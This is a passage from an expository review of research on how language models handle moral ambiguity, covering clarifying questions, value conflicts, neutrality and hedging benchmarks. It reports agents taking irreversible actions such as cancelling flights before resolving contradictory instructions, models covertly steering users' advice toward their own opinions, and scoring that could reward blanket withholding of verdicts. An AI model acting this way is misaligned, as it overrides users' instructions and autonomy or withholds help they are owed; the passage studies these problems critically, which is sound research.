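Divergence measures how much an answer moves the probabilities, but a person asking for advice cares whether the advice improves. Suppose a chatbot must recommend one verdict, and the percentages in the car-keys example are the chances that a well-informed judge would say "take the keys". If the chatbot asks nothing, its best recommendation is to take them, and the judge would agree 52.5% of the time. If it first finds out whether the father gets lost, it can recommend taking the keys if he does (95% agreement) and leaving them if he copes (90%). Average agreement rises to 92.5%, a gain of 40 percentage points, which decision theorists call the expected value of information.

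In a pure value conflict, judges split evenly no matter which father is involved. Agreement is 50% both before and after the question, so asking it does not help.

The two measures can give different results, as the table shows. In the third row, the answer to the question affects confidence but doesn't change the recommendation. Judges say "take the keys" 95% of the time after one answer and 60% after the other.

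| Case | Divergence (bits) | Agreement before | Agreement after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets lost or copes, equally likely | 0.62 | 52.5% | 92.5% | 40 points |
| The same, but 90% of fathers get lost | 0.62 | 86.5% | 94.5% | 8 points |
| Both answers favour taking the keys | 0.14 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Pure value conflict | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A question is worth asking when its gain, multiplied by the harm of a wrong verdict, exceeds the bother of answering it. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as that bother, the benefit of the question in the first row is four times the bother, and the question in the second row isn't quite worth asking. In the car keys case, a wrong verdict can be thousands of times as bad as the bother, so even an 8-point gain would easily justify a question. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, but a fuller version would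 count leaving the keys with a man who gets lost as worse than taking them from one who copes, if the daughter sees it that way.

### Other ways to bring out the context

A system can also list the details that would matter and let the user find her own case among them. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this. Given "setting a fire", it produces contexts that make the act more acceptable ("at a BBQ") or less acceptable ("to get revenge"), with a reason for each. Rao, Jiang and colleagues criticise ClarifyDelphi for eliciting only elementary contexts, one at a time, and for not explaining why a context matters. Their model's contexts can combine several details, such as camping in a field of dry grass.

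Rao and colleagues started with 212,000 contexts from GPT-3, many of them poor. A "critic" model trained on human ratings selected the better ones, and they used these to train a much smaller model to write contexts. The small model then generated new contexts, the critic filtered them, another filter removed repetitions, and the small model trained on the rest. Repeating this process produced 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions, and human raters judged about 86% of a sample valid.

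The critic approved 86% of the final model's first-choice contexts, compared with 77% of GPT-4's and 53% of GPT-3's. People accepted only 71% of the final model's contexts, compared with 56% of GPT-3's. The final model did improve on GPT-3, but the critic overstates how good the contexts are, probably in part because the model had trained on material the same critic selected. As with Delphi, using a model as the judge is convenient but inflates the scores of systems that have learned to produce what it approves.

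A model can build a conditional answer from contexts like these, and the reasons help the daughter recognise which details matter. The drawback is that a list covering every possibility about her father is longer than a question about one detail.

Other researchers have trained or prompted models to ask about what a person wants. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had one model question another that played a person with hidden preferences. They did this for 25,500 combinations of person and task, then trained the questioner on the questions that made a good final response more likely. After two rounds of training, its responses were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

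Li, Tamkin and colleagues tried something similar on a moral subject, without any training, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025, first circulated in 2023). They prompted GPT-4 to interview people for up to five minutes about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and then to predict each person's verdicts on 28 cases, such as a hungry thief or bread that someone had already stolen from the thief. Its predictions were better than those made with no information about the person, but only about as good as predictions from a paragraph that people wrote about their own views. Interviews did better than such paragraphs on the other two subjects, news recommendations and the format of email addresses.

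The moral experiment had only 20 to 30 people per method, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding. Those who had talked to the model gave much the same verdicts as those who hadn't, which is some evidence that the questions weren't steering them.

Unlike ClarifyDelphi's questions, these interviews are partly about values. If the daughter knows everything about her father and still can't decide, a chatbot could use one to help her work out how much his independence matters to her. This assumes that she has a stable view. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) used simulations to test a system that picks the questions whose answers should be most informative. This method learned preferences faster than asking without such selection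 when the answers contained a little noise, but it could be slower when the preferences themselves were unstable. People who are still making up their minds are therefore the most likely to give misleading answers, even though they are also the most likely to need such an interview.

### Noticing a gap and naming it

To ask a useful question unprompted, a model has to notice that something is missing and work out what it is. These abilities are fairly separate. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested both on problems in mathematics, logic and planning that lacked exactly one necessary fact. A simple example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" To test whether a model could identify the missing fact, the benchmark had it choose the right question from a list. The test of whether it noticed the gap mixed complete and incomplete problems and allowed the answer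 "not sure".

On school mathematics problems written as equations, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question 97% of the time. But it scored only 22 out of 100 at noticing which of these problems were incomplete, while random labelling would score 43. This score, called F1, combines the share of incomplete problems a model catches with the share of its "not sure" answers that are correct. In the planning tests, about 42% of problems were incomplete, but Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "not sure" on fewer than 5% of them. Across models and problems, the correlation between noticing that a problem was incomplete and choosing the right question ranged from 0.09 to 0.29.

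Li, Kim and Wang also repeated the logic test using only problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, but its choice of questions hardly improved.

The models in QuestBench date from 2024 and early 2025. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, several of them much newer, as agents that could do things such as send emails and cancel bookings. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and another in which a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification first. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores 0.

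The table gives this paired score for four of the models, in the three categories closest to the sources of moral ambiguity. The last column shows the average across all eight categories, which also include failing tools and high-stakes actions. The means for the three categories are calculated from the individual results.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | Conflicting constraints | All categories |
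|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 63.5% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 40.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 19.2% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Mean of 17 models | 51% | 39% | 33% | 45.7% |

Newer models generally do better, but progress is uneven. Agents got 80.6% of the tasks right when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Being able to do a task doesn't make a model more likely to hold back when it should, since models that completed the version of a task where they should act were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the paired version.

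Some of the failures matter more than a wrong answer in a chat because the model acts before it resolves the ambiguity. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Similarly, if an agent asks about the father's driving only after telling the licensing agency to revoke his licence, the answer comes too late to inform that decision.

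AgentAbstain's pairs come close to the matched versions that a test for moral questions would need. However, its "conflicting constraints" are contradictory instructions, which a user can often resolve by correcting one of them. The scoring also accepts a refusal wherever it accepts a question, so a high score shows that an agent noticed a problem, but not that it responded in the most helpful way.

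### Training models when to ask

Untrained models often ask at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what a speaker was referring to. It asked in 51.9% of the clear cases but only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, below the 79.2% it achieved when it never asked. Telling such a model to ask more would add questions, but not in the cases where they help.

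In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) use separate rewards for choosing when to ask and for the quality of the question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asks "Could you provide more context?", gets no useful information and gives a wrong total. Their trained model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and answers correctly.

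To reward a good question, they use a fixed copy of a language model to estimate how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply and without it:

gain = log P(correct answer | reply) − log P(correct answer | no reply).

If the reply raises that probability from 30% to 90%, for example, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the user only repeats the request, the gain is close to 0. A timing reward adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

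Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on questions about financial tables. Removing each reward in turn shows what it does. Answer quality is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with a maximum of 1.

| Training rewards | Answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Question quality only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
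| Timing only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The timing reward makes the model ask, and the other reward makes its questions more useful. But only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, a 26% rate of needless questions means that about three in five of the model's questions are unnecessary. The model asked much less often on two sets of general knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases.

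Neither reward can be used directly for moral questions. The gain requires a correct answer, which the car-keys question doesn't have, and the timing reward requires someone to label each question as ambiguous or clear. ClarifyDelphi's divergence could replace the gain, since it needs only verdicts that differ. The labels could come from people who vote on "Am I the Asshole", where the verdict INFO means that more information is needed. Those labels would reflect what the voters think is relevant, as Li, Wu and Meng acknowledge about their own labels. Their simulated user also always cooperated and knew what it wanted.

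Further training can make a model ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, some cases needed two or three questions. During one reinforcement learning run, the model gradually stopped asking a second question, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of these cases. Its overall reward was still 0.881, compared with 0.486 for the untrained model. If most users leave out only one detail, a system can score well on average and still regularly misjudge complicated cases, which are common among real moral questions.

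Models that reason at length before they answer have a different problem, because they tend to keep reasoning when they should stop. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with 83 people on questions that were missing information or had no definite answer for some other reason. People took about as long over these as over answerable questions, whereas the models tended to write longer chains of reasoning and performed worse than people. The models needed at most about a quarter of the chain to identify what was missing. The rest may have been repeated attempts to solve the problem anyway.

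Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether crucial information was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and shortened their reasoning by 44%, without making them worse at answerable questions.

Their tests counted "I don't know", a hedge and a clarifying question all as abstention, and included questions with unknown or subjective answers as well as questions with missing details. A model that answered every one of these with "it depends" would score well. This is a problem for moral advice, because training against that kind of score could easily teach a model to withhold verdicts more often without teaching it to ask the daughter anything.

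### Needless questions, delay and answers nobody can check

Each question takes the user's time, and some are pointless because the user has already given the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) includes a check for such questions in the reward used to train a model that asks about software tasks. A second model tries to answer each question from the information already supplied, and outputs "I don't know" if it can't. "Does your father have dementia?" would fail this check because the second model could answer it from the daughter's first sentence.

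A limit on the number of questions forces a model to choose the most valuable ones. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains coding assistants to do as well as possible while keeping the average number of questions per task within a limit. Each question counts separately, so a model can't stay within the limit by putting ten questions in one message. Limiting the average suits moral advice well, because the model can ask fewer questions in easy cases and more in hard ones.

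Simply telling a model the cost of asking doesn't seem to work. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gave models a choice between acting and asking, with a stated cost that rose from 1 to 10. The best policy was to ask when the cost was below about 5.3 and otherwise act. None of the six models responded sensibly to the cost. Qwen always asked, and another model asked in 11% to 89% of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt but not on the cost. A chatbot will probably be no better at judging for itself when the daughter is in a hurry.

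Training a model to ask questions doesn't have to slow it down overall. In an experiment with human participants, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that a trained assistant got better results than the original model while generating about half as much text per round. Most of the reduction was in its internal reasoning. Summaries of the exchanges also suggested that the trained assistant asked fewer yes/no questions and that people gave fewer hedged or speculative replies.

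The answers are a harder problem, because a chatbot usually can't check them. Even honest mistakes make asking much less useful. If the daughter is right only 80% of the time about whether her father gets lost, and is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, agreement with a well-informed judge rises from 52.5% to 75.5% instead of 92.5%, which is over 40% less improvement. If she lives abroad and is only guessing, asking her doesn't help, and the chatbot would do better to suggest that she ask her uncle or go for a drive with her father.

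People may also have a reason to mislead. One of ClarifyDelphi's rating instructions uses the case "I took the car from my neighbor". The question "Did you ask your neighbor beforehand?" is a good one because "yes" would turn a bad verdict into an acceptable one. But a thief could easily work out from the question that "yes" is the answer to give. Rewarding questions for their power to change the verdict generally creates this problem, because those are the questions where a user gains most by lying. ClarifyDelphi makes it slightly worse by showing the default verdict first, so the user knows how it needs to change, and then treating the reply as fact.

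Open questions help a little, because "How did you come to have the car?" reveals less about which answer would excuse the user than a question that needs only a "yes". A chatbot can also state what its verdict depends on, for example by saying "If your neighbour agreed, there is nothing wrong with it." A user who lied about the agreement then at least knows that the verdict doesn't apply to what he did.

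## How do models answer when the facts are fixed and values conflict?

Once the daughter has supplied every detail and an assessor has measured her father's risk, more questions about his driving will not settle whether to take his keys. Models' responses to such conflicts are hard to test because there is usually no reference answer to compare them with. Researchers have instead looked at whether models pick a side and whether they recognise that someone is torn between values.

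### An early survey of hard choices

The 2023 MoralChoice survey, published as *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, tested 28 models on two sets of scenarios. In each scenario, the models had to choose one of two actions. One action is clearly better in the 687 "low-ambiguity" scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, while both actions are open to objection in the 680 "high-ambiguity" ones. The models answered each high-ambiguity scenario 60 times across different question forms.

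Most models chose the better action in the clear cases and split their answers fairly evenly in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences in the ambiguous cases too, splitting roughly 80 to 20 on average. Four of the seven (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) also agreed closely with one another. All four chose not to help a terminally ill mother end her life, and to continue a revolution that would free many people but get others killed.

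In a summary for general readers, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), two of the researchers suspect that training on human preferences gives a model firm views even where common sense has no obvious answer. In this training, a model learns to produce the answers people prefer. Their explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because the four models were also among the largest, and Google hasn't published how it trained PaLM 2.

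An even split can also result from a lack of valid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under one question form, the survey recorded a 50% probability for each action, so a model that always refused would look perfectly undecided.

The "high-ambiguity" label is a bigger problem, because it covers several kinds of difficulty. In one scenario, your sister has a dangerous health condition and refuses her medicine, and you can force her to take it every day. The description doesn't mention her age or whether she understands the consequences of refusing. Forcing medicine on a six-year-old is very different from forcing it on a competent adult. GPT-4's answers strongly favored the opposite action to those of the other three models in its group, but this may reflect different assumptions about the sister's age or understanding.

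In another scenario, the leader of an island nation must decide whether to restrict everyone's movement during a deadly outbreak. The right choice depends on how deadly the virus is and whether restrictions would work, which a real leader might not know. The request from the dying mother is closer to a pure value conflict, though it leaves out whether doctors could still relieve her pain. The scenario in which a friend offers to write your final paper for money is hardly ambiguous, because nothing in the description excuses accepting.

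A language model wrote most of these scenarios from human examples, and the researchers removed any they thought too clear. Outside annotators confirmed that the low-ambiguity scenarios were clear-cut, but for the high-ambiguity ones they only recorded which moral rules each action broke. So the survey doesn't establish that people are divided over these 680 cases, or why they would be. Contextual MoralChoice later showed that added context can change what models choose in such dilemmas.

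### Can models tell when someone is torn?

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by describing a person's values along with the situation. It contains 345 long, human-written dilemmas about high-stakes decisions in medicine, business, journalism and government. Each dilemma comes with 11 descriptions of a "Character A", for a total of 3,795. Models had to judge whether the character would find a certain action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

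They define ambivalence as indecision caused by competing values. If the daughter were Character A, in one description she might care almost entirely about safety, so she would find taking the keys acceptable and feel no discomfort. In another, she would also value her father's independence but put safety first, so she would still find it acceptable but feel some discomfort. In a third, she would value both equally, and the correct answer would be "ambiguous". Each dilemma has one description of this third kind. Six of the others describe people whose values have changed or come under challenge.

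In this design, questions about value conflicts have correct answers because they are about what the character thinks, not what she ought to do. Three students who didn't know the intended answers agreed with one another almost perfectly.

The table shows accuracy for characters who hold both values equally and for those who put one first. The last column is the average of the two. Guessing would score 33% in each column, and a model that always identified the favoured side but never answered "ambiguous" would average 50%.

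| Model | Both values equal | One value first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (123B) | 62.9% | 85.2% | 74.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0% | 95.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 92.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 95.4% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.5% | 97.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 did worse than guessing on the ambivalent characters, so they were systematically picking a side. Llama 3.1 probably made the opposite mistake and called too many cases ambiguous.

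GPT-5's 24% understates its ability to recognise competing values. Some of the other descriptions are about people who used to favour one value and now endorse both equally, so "ambiguous" is again the correct answer about their present view. GPT-5 got 59.9% of these right. In 98.6% of cases, it also correctly answered that someone who puts one value first would still feel discomfort about the decision. It can apparently recognise both values and still give a one-sided verdict.

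The word "acceptable" may explain part of this. A daughter who is torn might find both taking the keys and leaving them acceptable, so "yes" would be a reasonable answer. Levi similarly thought that someone who hasn't settled how to balance their values could have several admissible options. The students didn't read the question that way, but a model might. If models do read it that way, their wrong answers should mostly be "yes".

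Lee and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Early commitment and overcommitment were more common when the answer was wrong. A model commits early when it favours one side before properly considering both, and overcommits when it keeps building the case for that side. In the car keys example, a model might read that the daughter worries about pedestrians, decide that safety matters most to her, and then treat everything she says about her father's independence as a minor regret.

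These patterns are partly the same error described another way, since any "yes" or "no" about an ambivalent character takes a side. The timing is more informative, because it suggests that a model might do better if it had to state the case for each side before giving a verdict, though the experiment didn't test this.

Sometimes the conflict appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. In one example, an employee must either debit a customer's account without consent or let a colleague lose her job. Qwen3-32B goes back and forth in its reasoning, including "maybe they see it as a necessary evil", but answers with an unqualified "No". Claude 4 Sonnet's answers matched the tone of its reasoning more closely.

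There is some evidence of the same thing inside models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used simple classifiers to find patterns of internal activity associated with moral themes such as care and loyalty. The pattern for a dilemma overlapped with those for the two themes in conflict, but most of it was specific to the dilemma. The study concludes that models represent the conflict between the themes, rather than a judgement that has already resolved it. However, the dilemma-specific part could also reflect the dilemma's subject or wording, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

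### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

A model's task also affects whether it takes a side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that divide people. When answering directly, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it compared two short texts, one for each side, and chose the better one or declared a tie. In the third task, two copies of a model debated the question over three rounds and another copy judged the debate.

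All five models were far less neutral when they compared two texts than when they answered directly. Debate also made nearly all of them less neutral on moral dilemmas. Their neutrality when answering directly depended on having a neutral option, and GPT-4o often picked a side when it had none.

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the neutrality of direct answers may be a facade. That goes a little too far, because the instructions told judges to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, and a judge can prefer the better essay without sharing its conclusion. When judges scored the texts separately, they often gave equal scores because both were well argued, so those scores are little evidence of the judges' views on the question itself.

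The practical concern is still valid because developers use models as judges when they train other models. A judge that regularly rates texts on one side of a dilemma higher could lead the next model to favor that side, without anyone having decided this.

The benchmark also includes far more than value conflicts. "Are there parallel universes?" depends on an unknown fact, and whether someone was wrong to dislike a Valentine's gift depends on details that the question leaves out. A better example of a value conflict is the case of four patients who will be paralysed unless doctors take bone marrow from a fifth, which would paralyse him instead. Neutrality means something different in each case, so we can learn little about value conflict from an average over all of them.

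### Looking for a third option

Most of these tests offer exactly two actions, which can make values look more opposed than they are. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One is a compromise that keeps an important aim from each side. The other reframes the problem, for example by involving someone the dilemma left out or by changing the time frame. In the car keys dilemma, a compromise would let the father drive only in daylight on roads he knows. A reframed option would have him agree now, while he still can, on the signs that will mean he has to stop.

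About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest were situations an AI agent might face. People wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma. The table shows how often each group chose one of the new options.

| Who chose | New options written by people | New options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
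| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People chose an alternative over the two original options more than half the time, regardless of who wrote the alternatives. This suggests that much of the difficulty in such dilemmas comes from having so few options.

Models chose the new options twice as often when GPT-5 had written them. The rate among open models rose from 34.5% to 75.1%, so GPT-5 favouring its own work can't be the only reason. Choi and colleagues caution that the two groups contained different dilemmas, but that probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because people's choices hardly changed between the groups. Models may all tend to favour options written in a certain style, which is worrying if they are to recommend such options to people.

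Choi and colleagues also report that models agreed with people more often when people chose a new option than when they chose an original one. Most of that difference arises because models chose a new option in about 60% of all dilemmas. If they had chosen at that rate while ignoring the content, they would have matched people about 60% of the time when people chose a new option and 40% when people chose an original one. The actual figures were only slightly higher, at about 67% and 50%.

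Models were good at writing alternatives. In head-to-head comparisons of reframed options, GPT-5's won 68% overall, compared with 24% for those written by people. On feasibility alone, GPT-5's options won 44% and people's won 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's led with 59%. The options were about 25 words long, and nobody tried them out. For example, a father who agrees to stop when he starts getting lost may not notice when it happens, or may not remember agreeing.

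A third option fully resolves a value conflict only if it is at least as good as both original options on every value involved. Compromises rarely meet this standard, as the earlier invented figures for the car keys illustrate. Suppose the father's yearly crash risk is 0.5%, and driving only in daylight on familiar roads cuts that risk to a quarter but also takes away a quarter of his independence. The table gives the expected loss from each option as a multiple of the loss from a year without independence.

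| Option | Crash 50 times as bad (uncle) | Crash 200 times as bad | Crash 1,000 times as bad (daughter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the keys | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| Take the keys | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Daylight driving only | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For someone with the middle weighting, the original options are equally good and the compromise is clearly better than both. The uncle would still rather leave the keys and the daughter would still rather take them, but the compromise is much better for each of them than the other's first choice. It raises the daughter's expected loss by 0.5 instead of 4, and the uncle's by about 0.06 instead of 0.75. A chatbot that suggests the compromise therefore helps this family, even though it doesn't settle whose weighting is right.

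### Disagreement between models as a sign of gaps in their rules

The conflict can also be between the model's own instructions, which developers set out in documents called model specifications. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where these instructions contradict each other or give no guidance.

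They started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. They drew random pairs and had models write user requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The process produced over 410,000 requests.

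Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of these scores measured how much the models disagreed. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's April 2025 specification to see whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in the specification. Three models judged the answers by majority vote. All five answers failed on 1.1% of random requests, but on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all fail, it may be that no answer could have passed. For example, when a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, one answer stressed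 fairness and another stressed the market. Both failed the requirement to take an objective point of view, and it is hard to see what useful answer would have met it.

Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find requests worth reading, but weak evidence about any particular request. On about 95% of the strongly disputed requests, at least one OpenAI model passed. The judges agreed only moderately, and answers they rated "ambiguous" counted as failures. Models from different companies may also disagree because their developers want different things. For example, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models tended to favour efficiency.

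Zhang and colleagues also see a gap in the rules wherever very different answers all comply with them. When a user asked how to build a tool for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. A more detailed rule would be useful in that case. It is less clear that a company should write a rule that makes every model give the same answer about the car keys.

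### Should the model take a side?

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question how a model should respond when values conflict. The model could take a reasoned stance, present the competing values, or leave the choice to the person asking.

The case for taking a stance is that the daughter has probably already noticed that safety and independence conflict, and she still has to decide what to do. A stance with reasons gives her an argument to test. If the chatbot tells her to take the keys because pedestrians never agreed to the extra risk, she can consider whether that reason persuades her. An open opinion is also easier to discount than a hidden one. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, first making each model pick a side and then asking for advice on behalf of a user with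 a stated leaning. It found that models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, although the extent varies greatly between developers, so a chatbot that professes no view may still steer the user towards one.

But a model's stance may not be worth much. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' stances on dilemmas can flip with the phrasing of the question, while the answers sound confident either way. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models diverge from people mainly in contested cases. And because a single model advises a huge number of families, its opinion could crowd out others. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) similarly warns that pushing models towards one answer could suppress trade-offs that depend on culture and relationships. Developers can address the instability by checking whether a stance stays the same when the question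 is reworded, but making a model more consistent would also make its influence more uniform and so increase the risk of crowding out other opinions.

By presenting the competing values, the model avoids overstating its confidence and may raise something the daughter has overlooked. Lee and colleagues point out that a definite answer to a truly ambivalent question can mislead people, sometimes with irreversible consequences.

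However, such answers often say very little. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) quotes a Claude reply about abortion that mentions ethics, bodily autonomy, human rights and religious beliefs without explaining what any of them implies. The user had asked for the model's stance on a public controversy, where declining to give one is defensible. The daughter would learn nothing from a similar list, because it wouldn't include what is lost by choosing each option. Balance can also be misplaced. Radharapu and colleagues, whose benchmark measures neutrality, acknowledge that disagreement among people isn't enough reason for a model to be neutral.

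The argument for leaving the choice to the daughter is that she knows her father, will live with the result, and is entitled to weigh the values herself. *Advising or Convincing?* cites the term "algorithmic paternalism" for the alternative, in which a system substitutes its judgement for the user's on questions with no right answer. The argument is convincing when the user bears most of the consequences. Here the father and other road users bear them too, so the daughter's preference alone can't settle the matter. A good adviser would object, for example, if she were happy to accept a 10% yearly risk of a serious crash.

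Deferring to someone's values also takes skill, because the model has to reason from priorities that may differ from its own. Lee and colleagues tested this by describing characters who put one value first and measuring how far the description moved each model's answers. The more strongly a model favoured a value by default, the less its answers tended to move towards the opposing one. This correlation was weak overall (−0.24), much stronger in the Qwen and Llama families, and not statistically significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

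A chatbot can combine the three responses by making its verdict conditional on values, just as it can make one conditional on missing details. It could tell the daughter to take her father's keys if she thinks strangers shouldn't bear any extra risk for his sake, and to try letting him drive only in daylight if she would accept the same risk from a neighbour's father. If she asks which option it favours, it can tell her and explain why. A conditional verdict works best when she has some idea of how she weighs these values. If she has none, the chatbot's opinion will help her more, but she will also be less able to resist it.

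## Do models confuse the sources and hedge alike across them?

Missing details, unknown facts and conflicting values call for different replies. A model hedges uniformly if it gives the same kind of hedge for all three. It can also confuse the sources without hedging uniformly, for example by asking the daughter for a crash probability that nobody knows.

### What would settle the question?

A decisive test would extend the matched versions suggested earlier for missing details to all three sources of ambiguity, so that the versions of each scenario differ only in what makes them hard. One version of the car-keys case would leave out whether the father gets lost, another would give every detail but no reliable estimate of his crash risk, and a third would add a measured risk of 0.5%. A control version, in which he is disoriented on every drive, would have a clear answer. People would first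 confirm that the other three versions are hard for the intended reasons. Models would then give free-form replies to several wordings of each version, many times over, and coders would record the kind of reply: a question about the missing detail, advice to investigate or take precautions, an account of what each option gives up, a vague hedge, or a plain verdict. This test would assess the replies users receive, unlike methods that estimate the source of ambiguity from the spread of a model's answers.

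There seems to be no published study that does this for moral questions, so the evidence below is indirect.

Mutual information, used earlier to measure how much a completion reveals about the verdict, could also measure how much the source of ambiguity reveals about the kind of reply. Suppose the three hard versions are equally common. A model that lists perspectives in 70% of its replies to every version, asks a question in 15% and suggests an investigation in 15% would score 0 bits, even if its replies sound careful. A model that gives the fitting reply 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time would score 0.66 bits, out of a possible 1.58. But a model that consistently gave a different wrong kind of reply to each source would also score well, so researchers would also need to report how often the reply fits.

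Coding replies by kind is harder than measuring how much they hedge. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a model rate hedging from 1 to 5, and opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all raise the rating. Two replies could both score 4 although one hedges about the father's driving and the other about the value of independence. Word lists are also unreliable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" in models' moral explanations and found no true hedges. About two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". Letting one reply carry several codes, as *What Did They Mean?* does, would help because a chatbot can ask a question and list perspectives in the same message.

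### Models that have to name the source

The clearest evidence of confusion comes from ConfuseBench, the benchmark in which Liu and colleagues paired sources of uncertainty with responses. None of its 650 cases were chosen for moral content. In 250 cases, the model lacks a document it needs. In another 250, the user's question is ambiguous, usually because GPT-4o removed key information from a clear question. In the other 150, a model had the right documents and still answered incorrectly. Six models had to choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step, which amounts to identifying the source of the uncertainty.

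The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o in 49%. Llama-3-70B scored only 41%, compared with 38% for a model that always asked the user. The table shows how often four of the models identified each source when it was present.

| Model | Missing document | Ambiguous question | Limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12% | 97% | 2% |
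| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 85% | 14% |

The high figures for ambiguous questions don't show that models are good at recognising ambiguity. When GPT-4o treated a question as ambiguous, it was right only 41% of the time, and the other three were right 39% to 41% of the time. Picking cases at random would have been right 38% of the time. So a model's judgement that a question was ambiguous revealed almost nothing about the question. This is close to uniform hedging, except that the models were choosing from a menu and not writing a reply. (GPT-4o's row implies an overall accuracy of about 41%, not 49%, so the two sets of results may cover different cases.)

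*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, some of them newer, on more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, or it could attribute the difficulty either to the question ("data uncertainty") or to its own limits ("model uncertainty"). Models confused the two kinds of uncertainty in both directions. When a maths problem left out how much chocolate one of the workers makes, they introduced symbols for the missing quantity and concluded that they weren't able to solve it. When asked which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a certain leap day, they called the question vague, although it was specific.

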